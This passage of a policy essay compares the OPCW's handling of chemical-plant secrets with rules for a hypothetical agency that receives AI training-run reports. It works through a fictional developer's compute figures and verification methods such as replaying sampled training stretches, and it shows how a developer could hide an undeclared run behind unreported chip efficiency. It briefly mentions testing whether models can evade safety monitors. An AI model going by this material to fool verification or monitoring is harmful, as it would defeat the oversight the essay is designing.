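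Inspections are also not independent, because the same inspectors visit many plants. A dishonest inspector could steal from all of them, so the number of inspectors may matter more than the number of inspections. If, for illustration, 500 people had worked as inspectors since 1997 and none had been caught selling secrets, the upper bound on the share who sold them would be 0.6% with perfect detection and 6% with a *q* of 10%.

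The calculation doesn't work at all for hacking, because a single intrusion could expose the declarations of thousands of plants. Years without a successful attack on the OPCW's files would not make the next attack less harmful.

### Reasons a theft might stay hidden

If Marlo Colours opened a plant that used Calder's catalyst, Calder would probably suspect a former engineer, a supplier or a hacker before it thought of an inspector who had spent a few days in Ohio. Even if it suspected the inspector, it would struggle to prove the theft. Thefts through inspections could therefore go unnoticed among ordinary cases of industrial espionage.

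The same reasoning suggests that such thefts are rare. Marlo could hire a Calder engineer who has run the process for years and knows which steps go wrong. An inspector has seen the diagram and walked through the plant, but probably couldn't explain how to fix a bad batch. A competitor with a choice would usually prefer the engineer. Inspectors might be more attractive to a foreign government that wanted information on many plants.

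Companies also have reasons not to report a theft. A public complaint could alarm customers and investors, and might encourage other competitors to look for the stolen process. Outside the United States, the company might have little chance of compensation. Even if the OPCW investigated, the public might never learn what was stolen or from which company.

Victims' silence is less likely to have hidden a large number of thefts. The OPCW inspects plants in dozens of countries, and some victims would probably have told their trade associations. The associations made data protection a condition of supporting the treaty, and they still work with the OPCW. Their joint coordination group met twice in 2023 and once in 2024, when it discussed cybersecurity among other subjects. The summaries of these meetings in the OPCW's annual reports don't mention complaints about stolen data, though the OPCW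 might leave such complaints out.

A simpler explanation is that the OPCW holds little that a competitor would pay for. Most declarations contain few or no business secrets, and process diagrams and customer lists normally stay at the plant.

If so, the clean record doesn't show how well the OPCW would guard more valuable secrets. It is better evidence that collecting little information prevents leaks than that safes, numbered copies and secrecy agreements protect what the OPCW does collect.

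Thieves have easier ways to get company secrets, and the files contain few valuable ones. Together, these facts are enough to explain why no theft has become public. Some thefts have probably gone unreported too, but the inspection figures can't show how many.

### The inspections that drug companies didn't want

Companies can block inspections even if no inspector has ever stolen a secret from them. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors. Governments spent years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to plants, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Drug companies' fear for their secrets was one of several obstacles. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) lists disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence (research on protection against germ weapons) and export controls.

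The draft's confidentiality rules were much like the OPCW's. The draft allowed governments to take whatever steps they considered necessary to protect sensitive information, in line with the protocol, and required the head of the new organisation to set up a strict system for handling it. Drug companies evidently found these promises insufficient. In 2001 the OPCW had been operating for only four years, so its record could not have reassured them much.

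They also had better reasons to worry than many chemical companies. Daley cites the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that biotechnology is hard to inspect because weapons work looks like legitimate work and can take place in the same buildings. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An inspector would therefore have to look closely at equipment and processes unrelated to weapons, which might be the company's most valuable secrets.

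Samples would have been a particular problem. A jar of thiodiglycol might give a chemist clues to Calder's process, but not the whole process. A sample from a fermenter might contain the living microbe that makes a company's drug, and a competitor could grow more of it. Inspectors could reduce this risk by testing only for listed germs and destroying the sample at the plant, but they might then miss a germ that someone had altered.

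Some drug makers must now accept chemical inspections because the ingredients of many medicines are organic chemicals. In 2024, OPCW member states discussed highly active drug ingredients and production processes that use biology during consultations on industry checks. If inspections at such plants go well, drug companies might fear biological inspections less, though the chemical inspectors' record with samples is still very short.

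Better protection for company secrets might not have saved the protocol, since the disputes over biodefence and export controls would have remained. But its failure suggests that a good record elsewhere may not be enough to persuade an industry whose secrets are harder to separate from what inspectors need to see. The chemical industry had helped design its own inspections before the treaty was finished, and it could keep its most valuable secrets at the plant. Drug companies had less reason to think that a similar arrangement would work for them.

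## What a report on an AI training run would reveal

An AI company's equivalents of Calder's process diagram are the finished model, its training code and its training data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) singles out these three as the information that most needs protection when outsiders check AI development. A training-run report need not contain any of them. It would look more like Calder's annual declaration, with a place, dates and quantities. But a rival can calculate more from an AI company's quantities than from Calder's tonnage.

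No international agency collects such reports yet, so the table lists the information such an agency would probably request. The last column gives rough estimates. An AI model consists largely of parameters, numbers that training adjusts. It reads text as tokens, short words or pieces of longer ones. The usual measure of a run's size is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

| Field | What a rival company could learn | What a foreign government could learn | How long it stays useful |
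|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | That it has a new competitor | Which company to spy on | Until the company announces a model |
| Site | Which data centre or cloud provider the company uses | Where to aim a cyberattack or sabotage | Years |
| Dates | When to expect the next model | How far along another country's developers are | Months |
| Chips | How much computing capacity the company has | Whether its limits on chip exports are working | One or two years |
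| Total computation | Roughly what the run cost | How ambitious the project is | About a year |
| Model size | What it costs to serve customers | How much hardware a stolen copy would need | Until a new model replaces it, often within a year |
| Data | How much to collect, and possibly which sources to use | Whether the model has studied subjects such as virology | Several years |
| Test results | How good the next model is | Whether it could help with cyberattacks or weapons | Months for scores, longer for weaknesses |

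Most of these facts lose their value quickly because companies replace their models often. The main exceptions are the site, the data and any weaknesses that testers find. A method for bypassing a model's safeguards may also work on its successor, so a report that described the method could stay dangerous after the company had withdrawn the model.

The data field can be harmless or very revealing, depending on how much detail it requires. A rival could learn from the number of tokens how much text to collect. A list of sources, with the share of each, would come closer to showing a rival how to assemble the same data, and could also help anyone who wanted to sue the company for using their work.

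In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job on their chips but publish only totals. One entry in their sample log lists the user's name, the type of chip, the chip-hours used (96,000), the model and the name of the data mixture. The public would see only a breakdown of the company's computing, such as 66% for research on making models more capable. The log could stay at the company, as Calder's diagram stays in Ohio.

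Companies' views of what is secret can also change, so a permanent list of secret fields would soon be out of date. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now publishes some figures on how it divides its computing power, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Anthropic published its own the next month, though its chief science officer noted in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that companies rarely share such data.

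### How harmless fields combine

Suppose a fictional company, Larkfield AI, reports that it trained a model on 20,000 chips for 90 days. The chips' manufacturer advertises a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the most the chips could have done is:

20,000 × 10^15 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP

Larkfield also reports that the run took 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A rival can divide this by the maximum to find Larkfield's efficiency:

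(6.2 × 10^25) ÷ (1.56 × 10^26) ≈ 40%

No company reaches 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other, and breakdowns interrupt the work. Larkfield's engineers may have worked for years to reach 40%. A rival that gets only 30% from the same chips would need 120 days for the same run. The report doesn't explain how Larkfield did it, but it shows the rival that 40% is possible and how much time it would save.

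The report also gives the model's size, 500 billion parameters. This lets the rival estimate the training data with a common rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6ND

Here *C* is the total computation, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and training needs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. So the rival calculates:

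D ≈ (6.2 × 10^25) ÷ (6 × 5 × 10^11) ≈ 2.1 × 10^13

That is about 21 trillion tokens, or 41 per parameter. Companies run expensive experiments to find a good ratio of data to model size, and the rival can now start from Larkfield's ratio.

Larkfield reported neither its efficiency nor its data. Leaving out another field, such as the total computation, might not have helped much either. The rival could still guess that the efficiency was between 30% and 50%, as it is for many large runs, and conclude that Larkfield used between 16 and 26 trillion tokens.

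Reporting the computation only as a range, such as 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, would have a similar effect. The range alone is consistent with any efficiency from 6% to 64%, so it would hide the efficiency well. But the rival could still estimate the amount of training data from the chips, the dates and the model's size. To hide that too, Larkfield would have to be vague about at least one of those three.

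### Where the calculation goes wrong

The rule of thumb assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token, but many large models use only some of them. If Larkfield's model used a tenth of its 500 billion parameters for each token, the same computation would cover about 207 trillion tokens. The rival therefore needs to know how many parameters the model uses for each token. A report that gave only the total would mislead anyone who assumed the model used them all.

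The rule also counts a token again each time the model trains on it, so Larkfield might have used 21 trillion different tokens once, or half as many twice. The rule ignores some of the extra computation needed for long documents. Some companies save memory by having chips repeat part of the calculation. If Larkfield did this and counted the repeats, the 6 in the formula would be closer to 8, and the estimate would fall to about 15.5 trillion tokens.

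Reinforcement learning causes a bigger problem because the rule wasn't designed for it. In this later stage of training, the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. If a third of Larkfield's computation went into this stage, the first stage would have used only about 14 trillion tokens.

The efficiency figure is also uncertain. Many chips can work about twice as fast when they calculate with less precise numbers. If the peak speed for Larkfield's number format was really 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second, its efficiency was 20%, not 40%.

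These problems would confuse engineers at another AI company less than they would confuse an outsider, because the engineers know which designs and number formats are likely. The engineers could also combine the report with Larkfield's prices, job advertisements and published research.

### One sentence from Anthropic

Something similar happened in December 2026, with much less information. On 4 December, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). By the next day, Vladimir_Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, had used this to revise his estimates for a group of Claude models (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

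He had believed that these models, Anthropic's Opus 4 series, had about 650 billion active parameters, but he now guessed 450 billion. He also halved his estimates of the computing power, from the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 25,000, and of the data, from 120 tokens per parameter to 60. He lowered his estimate of the efficiency from 60–70% to perhaps 40%, partly to fit what he believed about Anthropic's profit margins.

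The new guesses agree with the disclosure. With 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, the rule of thumb gives about 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. But other combinations would fit too, and Anthropic hasn't confirmed any of them. The disclosure also gave only an upper limit, which covered most of a year's models. A report with an exact figure for each model would have left Nesov much less to guess.

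### What Europe asks for

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring training-run reports. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this total, or of learning that it will. Since companies plan large runs well ahead, the notice may be due before training ends, while the run's dates and the model's existence are still valuable secrets.

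The notice must show that the model meets the test. The developer must also keep a much fuller file, which the Commission's AI Office can request. The file includes the number of parameters, the amount and origin of the data, the computation, the training time and the energy used. An official with this file would hardly need Larkfield's report, because it contains most of what the rival had to calculate.

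Article 78 of the Act protects this information by requiring everyone who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only what is "strictly necessary", a limit at least as narrow as the OPCW's "minimum amount". They must also have effective cybersecurity and delete the data as soon as they no longer need it. The OPCW's classifications, by contrast, last indefinitely by default.

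The Act is less specific about who may read a file. Article 78 doesn't set classification categories or require numbered copies or lists of authorised readers. The Commission and national authorities may exchange confidential information with each other and with regulators outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements, and the developer cannot veto this. The public gets a list of the models with systemic risk and a summary of each model's training content, but not the technical file.

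A developer could sue the EU over a leak. The EU's treaties require it to compensate for any damage that its institutions or staff cause in their work, whereas the OPCW accepts no liability for its staff's breaches of confidentiality. But the developer would have to prove that the leak came from the Commission, which could be as hard for Larkfield as it was for Calder.

The notification duty and Article 78 have applied since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before the rules began. The Act covers companies that supply models to the European market, so a company could train a large model purely for its own use elsewhere without having to report it.

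### What California and New York ask for

The United States nearly had a national system of reports. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP. BIS, which also collects American chemical declarations, proposed in 2024 to collect the reports every quarter. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS issued a final rule.

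The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold but doesn't require developers to report a run's computation, chips, site, size or data. When a developer releases a model above the threshold, it must publish basic facts such as the release date, the languages and the intended uses. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. Larkfield's rival couldn't do either calculation from these disclosures.

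The developer can redact trade secrets from what it publishes, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. So the developer initially decides what is secret, as a government does when it classifies a declaration for the OPCW.

Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. All developers of models above the threshold must report serious safety incidents to the office within 15 days. The public can't obtain either kind of report under the state's public records law.

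Inside the office, only staff with "a specific need to know" may see the reports on internal use. The OPCW has a similar rule. The office or the Attorney General may share incident reports more widely, with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. They must first "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets, but they don't need the developer's consent. Developers that break the law's rules face fines of up to $1 million, but these fines don't apply to officials who leak a report.

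New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That version is closer to California's law, although some provisions differ markedly. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

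The original version of New York's RAISE Act would have given the public a redacted safety plan and let the state's Attorney General see the full one. Under the final version, reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that the department has broad power to make rules. Developers will have to watch for new rules, which could affect both what they report and how the office handles it.

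Only the European law, of the three, collects figures that would let someone calculate Larkfield's secrets. California officials know more about a company's safety problems than about its training runs.

### Models below the line

Computation is a convenient threshold because a company can estimate it before training starts, whereas the company can't know how well a model will do on a dangerous task until the model exists. Under California's law, the state's Department of Technology must review the threshold every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can check this.

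Anthropic's disclosure reveals a problem with laws that start at 10^26 FLOP, because most of the company's 2026 models fell below that threshold, including some that were among the most capable in the world. California's threshold counts reinforcement learning and other later training as well as the original run, but so does Anthropic's figure, according to backslashN, the user who started the LessWrong discussion.

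Most of these Claude models therefore seem to fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, so the law would not require Anthropic to publish a report on them or notify the state of incidents involving them. Anthropic would still have to publish a safety framework if it had trained or begun to train one model above the threshold. Nesov thought Anthropic's most powerful models were probably above the threshold.

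As training methods improve, more models will fall below the threshold. Nesov guessed that methods developed in 2026 had made training about three times as efficient. If so, a company could now match a model that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP using only 10^26. Companies may also keep their training compute just under the threshold to avoid the law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says some observers worry about this.

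One response is to lower the threshold, perhaps to Europe's 10^25 FLOP, but an agency would then receive reports from many more companies. At 40% efficiency, Larkfield's 20,000 chips would take 145 days to reach 10^26 FLOP but about two weeks to reach 10^25, and a company with 3,200 such chips could reach 10^25 in 90 days. Some of the added companies would be small and depend on a single model, and a leaked report could reveal such a company's entire strategy. A larger collection of reports would also be more tempting to hackers.

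On 30 November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP because it could impose costs on smaller developers. He also argued that leading models used about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times as much, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakened his argument about leading models, at least for most of its own, but didn't address the costs to smaller developers.

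The alternative is to ask for more revealing information, and Kaplan's figures show why an agency might want it. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them but scored only 137. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, so an agency that looked only at pretraining would have missed it.

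Kaplan wants companies to measure capabilities after training, whether models can evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. California may move in a similar direction. In November 2026, a state report recommended independent testing at every stage of training, development and release, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These are only recommendations. If they were adopted, testers would learn far more than they could from a form about chips and dates.

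Companies already guard this kind of information closely. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR, which evaluates AI, study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". An agency would need to see that evidence to judge the risk for itself, and Anthropic's competitors would have good reason to try to steal it.

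## Confidentiality rules for an agency that receives training-run reports

The most detailed proposal for an international AI agency would have it collect much more than information about chips and dates. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) to stop anyone from building an AI capable of destroying humanity. Governments would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and report any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before it started, including all the training code in each report. ISIA staff could inspect the data under supervision and request copies of the model, including the finished version.

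Larkfield AI's run of 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP is 62 times the limit, so the treaty would forbid it. A training run on all 20,000 of the company's chips at 40% efficiency would pass the reporting threshold after about 21 minutes. The ISIA would therefore receive reports on many routine experiments, and anyone who read them in order could see what a company's researchers were trying and what they had given up.

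### Secrecy in the existing proposals

The ISIA would promise not to share information about a declared run unless it decided that the run violated the treaty. In that case, it would give every member government enough information to judge for itself. *Article XIII* of the If Anyone Builds It draft also lets the Director-General share details with governments or the public if this "may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction". The draft's articles on reports, inspections and disputes do not include classification categories or compensation for leaks.

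A later proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), relies less on a central agency. It keeps the same thresholds but puts the United States and China in charge, and supports each country's own efforts to check on the other. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these checks could leak sensitive information, but consider the risk worth taking.

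*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) names the OPCW as one model for a system that could halt large training runs by controlling chips. The system would include a global register of computing power and identity checks on buyers. These records would reveal a cloud provider's customers, and the OPCW's confidentiality policy puts a detailed customer list in its strictest category.

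*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the IAEA's tools. One is the itemised list of nuclear material that each plant must submit. The AI counterpart would be a private inventory of a data centre's chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec thinks developers would be more willing to take part if the inventories stayed confidential, as nuclear declarations do, but rates the idea as hardly feasible for now because no agency has the power to demand the inventories.

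Governments proposed much less in 2026. In May the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a protocol with China to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. In September the two countries discussed warning each other about dangerous AI incidents, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). Neither plan, as described, involves reports on training runs. A company, OpenAI, suggested a global body that could resemble the IAEA and include China, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). The Stack reported in July that UN leaders might use a meeting in May 2027 to start discussing a treaty.

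The rules below assume a more modest agreement than the ISIA's, similar to an example that Daley uses. Under this agreement, companies may train large models, but their governments must declare every run above a threshold in advance and let an agency check it.

### Who should receive the reports

Governments receive each other's chemical declarations so that they can check on one another. If an AI agency did the same, its reports would reach the governments whose companies and intelligence services could use them most. Sharing reports only between the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, would give Larkfield's figures to the governments of its strongest competitors, while every other country would receive no reports. PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) makes a similar complaint about safety testing, that Britain and the United States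 test new models by agreement with the companies while the other 191 countries don't have the same assurance.

The IAEA's approach would keep the reports away from rivals, but governments would have to trust the agency's staff, as the IAEA's members already must. Daley objects that "trust the inspector" is "not a security architecture".

An AI agency should copy the IAEA's restrictions on the reports but share its conclusions as widely as the OPCW shares declarations. Every member government would receive a certificate for each run, stating that the agency had checked the run and whether it was within the agreed limits. Daley warns that even a series of very general statements can reveal how often a laboratory trains models, so the agency should issue certificates on fixed dates, perhaps once a quarter.

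Governments also need a way to check their own intelligence against what other countries have declared. An IAEA member with a satellite photograph of a suspicious building can't find out whether the other country has declared it. An AI agency could answer such questions with a yes or no, but it would have to limit which questions it answers, because a government could learn a great deal by asking many of them. Suppose a government knew that Larkfield's run took between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and could ask whether the total was above any figure it chose. Each answer would halve the range (on a logarithmic scale), and seven answers would give the total to within about 2%. The agency should therefore answer only whether a site is in its register and whether a run exceeded a limit in the treaty. It should also require evidence for each question about a site, so that no government can ask about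 every building on a map.

A group of member governments could also test the agency, much as the OPCW tests its laboratories with control samples. They could run a small data centre that secretly broke the rules and see whether the agency noticed. Publishing the results would show members how good the inspectors were without exposing any company.

If the agency finds a violation, governments will want evidence before they act. Under the ISIA draft, all of them would receive it. A better rule would let a small panel of technical experts, including some from the accused and accusing countries, examine the full evidence on the agency's premises. Other governments would get the panel's reasons and the facts relevant to the violation, such as how far the run exceeded the limit, which they can understand without seeing the training code.

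### What Larkfield would send

The OPCW may ask only for the minimum it needs. That rule is worth copying, but the agency should apply it to the form as a whole. Larkfield's rival worked out the amount of training data by combining fields that each looked harmless. Before adopting a form, the agency should hire engineers to calculate whatever they can from it, then remove fields or make them less precise until the engineers can't calculate anything important.

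Inspectors can check some facts even if the underlying data stays at the company. Larkfield would send the agency a fingerprint of its data, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, but nobody can work out the contents from the code. If Larkfield later shows inspectors different data, its fingerprint won't match the one the company sent.

| Field | Larkfield's figure | What the agency holds | What other governments get |
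|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Larkfield AI | The name, under a code number in the run file | The country |
| Site | One data centre | The address, in a separate chip register | A yes or no if they ask about a site |
| Dates | 90 days | The start and end dates | The quarter in which the run ended |
| Chips | 20,000 | The number, in the chip register | Nothing |
| Total computation | 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP | The range 10^25 to 10^26 | The same range |
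| Model size | 500 billion parameters | Nothing | Nothing |
| Data | 21 trillion tokens | A fingerprint | Nothing |
| Test results | Scores and known weaknesses | Pass or fail on each agreed test | Pass or fail overall, and a warning if there is danger |

A thief who stole both the chip register and the run file would know the chips and the dates. By assuming an efficiency of 30% to 50%, the thief could narrow the total compute to between 4.7 and 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the range in the file would give little protection. Leaving out the model's size protects Larkfield better. If the thief could guess only that the model had between 300 and 800 billion parameters, the estimate of the training data would range from 10 to 43 trillion tokens, which is probably no more precise than what a competent rival could estimate from public information.

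The country alone would often identify the developer, because few companies can afford such runs, so code numbers would delay a thief briefly at most. The agency should assume that everyone knows who trained the model, and protect the figures instead. It should also publish no national total that covers fewer than three developers, and even with three or more it should check that one company doesn't account for nearly all of the total. If a country had only two developers and the agency published their combined computation as 9 × 10^25 FLOP, Larkfield could subtract its own 6.2 × 10^25 and learn that its rival had used 2.8 × 10^25. With three developers, two would have to share their figures to work out the third's.

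The OPCW's three categories would work for an AI agency if the treaty fixed the category of each field in a report, which would give governments less opportunity to mark everything as highly sensitive. Each category should also have an end date, because secrets about a training run lose their value sooner than secrets about a chemical process. The run's dates could become unclassified when Larkfield released the model, and the number of chips after two years. The address and any known weakness of the model should stay secret until someone reviews them, since disclosing either can remain dangerous for longer.

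### Checking a run without seeing the model

If Larkfield keeps most of the facts to itself, the agency needs another way to find out whether Larkfield's report is true. Baker and colleagues divide this problem in two. The agency has to confirm that the declared run happened as Larkfield described it, and that nobody used the same chips, or hidden ones, for something else.

For the declared run, the agency could repeat small parts of it on a separate group of chips that both sides trust. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a larger version, a data centre that the countries involved have all inspected and that runs calculations without revealing private information. The check might work like this:

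1. While it trains the model, Larkfield sends the agency fingerprints of its code, its data and the state of the model every ten minutes.
2. After each ten-minute stretch, the agency decides at random whether to check it. Larkfield can delete the saved state of the model if the agency doesn't choose that stretch.
3. For a chosen stretch, Larkfield loads the code, the data and the starting state into the trusted cluster. The cluster compares them with the fingerprints.
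4. The cluster repeats the ten minutes of training and compares the result with the state that Larkfield recorded. It has to allow for tiny differences, because large computations don't come out exactly the same every time.
5. The cluster reports only whether the results matched, and then erases everything.

A trusted cluster of 200 chips would be 100 times slower than Larkfield's 20,000, so each ten-minute stretch would take it about 17 hours. In 42 days it could check 60 of the 12,960 stretches in the run. If Larkfield had falsified a share *f* of them, the chance of choosing at least one false stretch would be:

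P = 1 − (1 − f)^60

This is about 95% if Larkfield falsified 5% of the run, but only 45% if it falsified 1%. One per cent of a 90-day run is less than a day of computing, which may be too little to matter.

The harder part is showing that nothing else happened on the chips. Larkfield reports that its run took 90 days at 40% efficiency. Suppose its engineers had secretly reached 50%. They could have finished the declared run in 72 days and used the other 18 for a second model:

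20,000 × 10^15 × 0.5 × 18 × 86,400 ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above Europe's threshold for a model with systemic risk, and every repeated stretch would still match. To rule it out, the agency needs to know how efficient Larkfield's chips could be, which is one of the company's most valuable secrets. The IAEA had much the same problem with Brazil's centrifuges at Resende. At Larkfield, the trusted cluster could time the code itself and report only whether the declared run accounted for all the chips' time. Power meters at the data centre would help show whether the chips were busy when they should have been idle.

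Some checks don't require access to code. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. The group could still run a model that answers customers' questions, which requires little data exchange with the outside, but it couldn't efficiently join thousands of other chips in a large training run. An inspector would only have to examine the cables and the equipment that limits the connections.

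When the agency tests the finished model, Larkfield doesn't want the agency to copy it, and the agency doesn't want Larkfield to see the test questions and train the model to pass them. Some chips can already run a program that both sides have approved, in a locked area that neither can look into. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a powerful government.

### What exists and what needs research

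| Part of the system | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Inspectors and cameras could start at once | Permission to enter data centres |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Other treaties and agencies have used them | Evidence of how well they would work against a determined government |
| Repeating parts of a run | The basic method | Trusted clusters, and tests for code or data written to fool the check |
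| Power meters and devices that monitor traffic between chips | Some suitable technology may exist | Tamper-proof versions, and reliable ways to interpret the readings |
| Security features in AI chips | Some versions are common | Designs that rival governments would trust |

Harack and colleagues conclude that countries can't yet verify compliance with rules about what happens inside data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), by American, Chinese and other researchers, still described the available methods as varying in maturity. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, is more optimistic and points out that cryptography can already prove that an event happened without revealing a model's parameters or data. That is true of the mathematics, but the machine built to run it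 may have a hidden flaw.

*Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a device with two security processors, one built by each of two rival blocs of governments. The device shuts down if the processors' results differ, so a hidden flaw in one could be exploited only if the other had the same flaw. The paper also proposes taking apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, this would give a 63% chance of finding at least one. But a few tampered devices might be enough to steal a model, and the sample would almost certainly miss so few.

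Until the technology is ready, the agency can rely more on inspectors, who could visit Larkfield's data centre, count the chips and read its logs on the premises, as chemical inspectors read process diagrams in Ohio. Such visits would reveal more than the trusted cluster would, so a new agency should begin with only a few fields that it can check by simple means, and add others when it has a safe way to check them.

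### Files that attackers can't reach

The IAEA keeps its more sensitive information on systems with no internet connection, and an AI agency should do the same for all its reports because attackers are likely to use AI. GCSP lists cyberattacks among the main dangers of advanced models, and reports that government analysts have already documented hostile states using them. An attacker could run many copies of such a model at once, each trying a different way to break in.

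The agency could receive reports through a device that lets data pass in only one direction, so that an intruder on the internet could not copy files out. Fingerprints could arrive the same way. A bribed employee could still carry data out on a USB drive, as Henderson did at the OPCW, so the computers that hold reports should have no working ports for portable drives.

Old files also become more dangerous as analysis improves. A future AI might combine ten years of chip counts and dates with satellite pictures, job advertisements and power records to infer things that nobody thought the files could reveal. An AI agency should therefore follow the European rule and delete each report once the agency no longer needs it, rather than copy the OPCW's indefinite classifications. It might delete Larkfield's report two years after the run and keep only the certificate and the fingerprints.

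The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It would instead let the ISIA collect training code and finished models from companies around the world. A successful thief would get all of them. Even perfect access rules would not make up for this risk, and a company could never recall a stolen model. Code and models should therefore stay with their developers, or enter the trusted cluster only during a check.

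### Staff who used to work for a competitor

An agency that checks training runs needs people who understand them, and most of those people have worked for an AI company. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of people could contribute to the most advanced research. Far fewer have led a large run. In 2025 David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very expensive run, according to If Anyone Builds It. Excluding everyone who has worked in the industry would leave the agency unable to spot a clever deception.

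Several OPCW rules would suit the agency without much change, including the need-to-know rule, the records of who opened each file and the 30 days' notice to governments before someone gets access. Governments should pass that notice on to the company whose files are involved, so that it can object if a new analyst recently worked for its main rival. The agency could then assign the analyst to other companies' files instead.

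The OPCW's rules on staff finances and later jobs are too weak for the AI industry. An AI researcher may own shares in a former employer that are too few to require disclosure under those rules but still give the researcher a strong interest in its success. Agency staff should sell such shares before they start. When they leave, they should wait two years before joining a developer, and the agency should pay their salaries during that time. Most of the figures they had seen would be out of date by then, but a few secrets last longer, so secrecy agreements should have no end date.

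Ties to governments matter as much as ties to companies. For factories that make verification devices, Aarne and Petrie recommend background checks for links to intelligence agencies and having someone from each major bloc on site at all times. A pair from rival blocs would also be useful at the trusted cluster, where each person could watch the other load and erase the data. But it would be a bad idea to have such a pair read Larkfield's report, because two rival governments would then each have someone who had seen it.

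### Investigating a leak in days

The OPCW's distinction between a breach and a violation is worth keeping because it lets the agency punish carelessness before it causes harm. But the OPCW's investigations can take more than three months, which is too slow. By then, Larkfield might have released its model, and a rival that learned the release date early could have released its own first. An AI agency should warn the company within 72 hours of finding signs of a leak, the same time New York will give developers to report critical incidents.

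Larkfield should also be able to complain directly, without persuading its government to act. The investigator should not report to the Director-General, who has an interest in finding that the leak came from somewhere else. The agency needs to tell suspects the charges and give them a chance to answer, or a tribunal may cancel the punishment years later, as happened to the OPCW in Whelan's case. If the investigation finds that someone leaked deliberately, the agency should normally waive that person's immunity, whether or not the company can already prove a loss.

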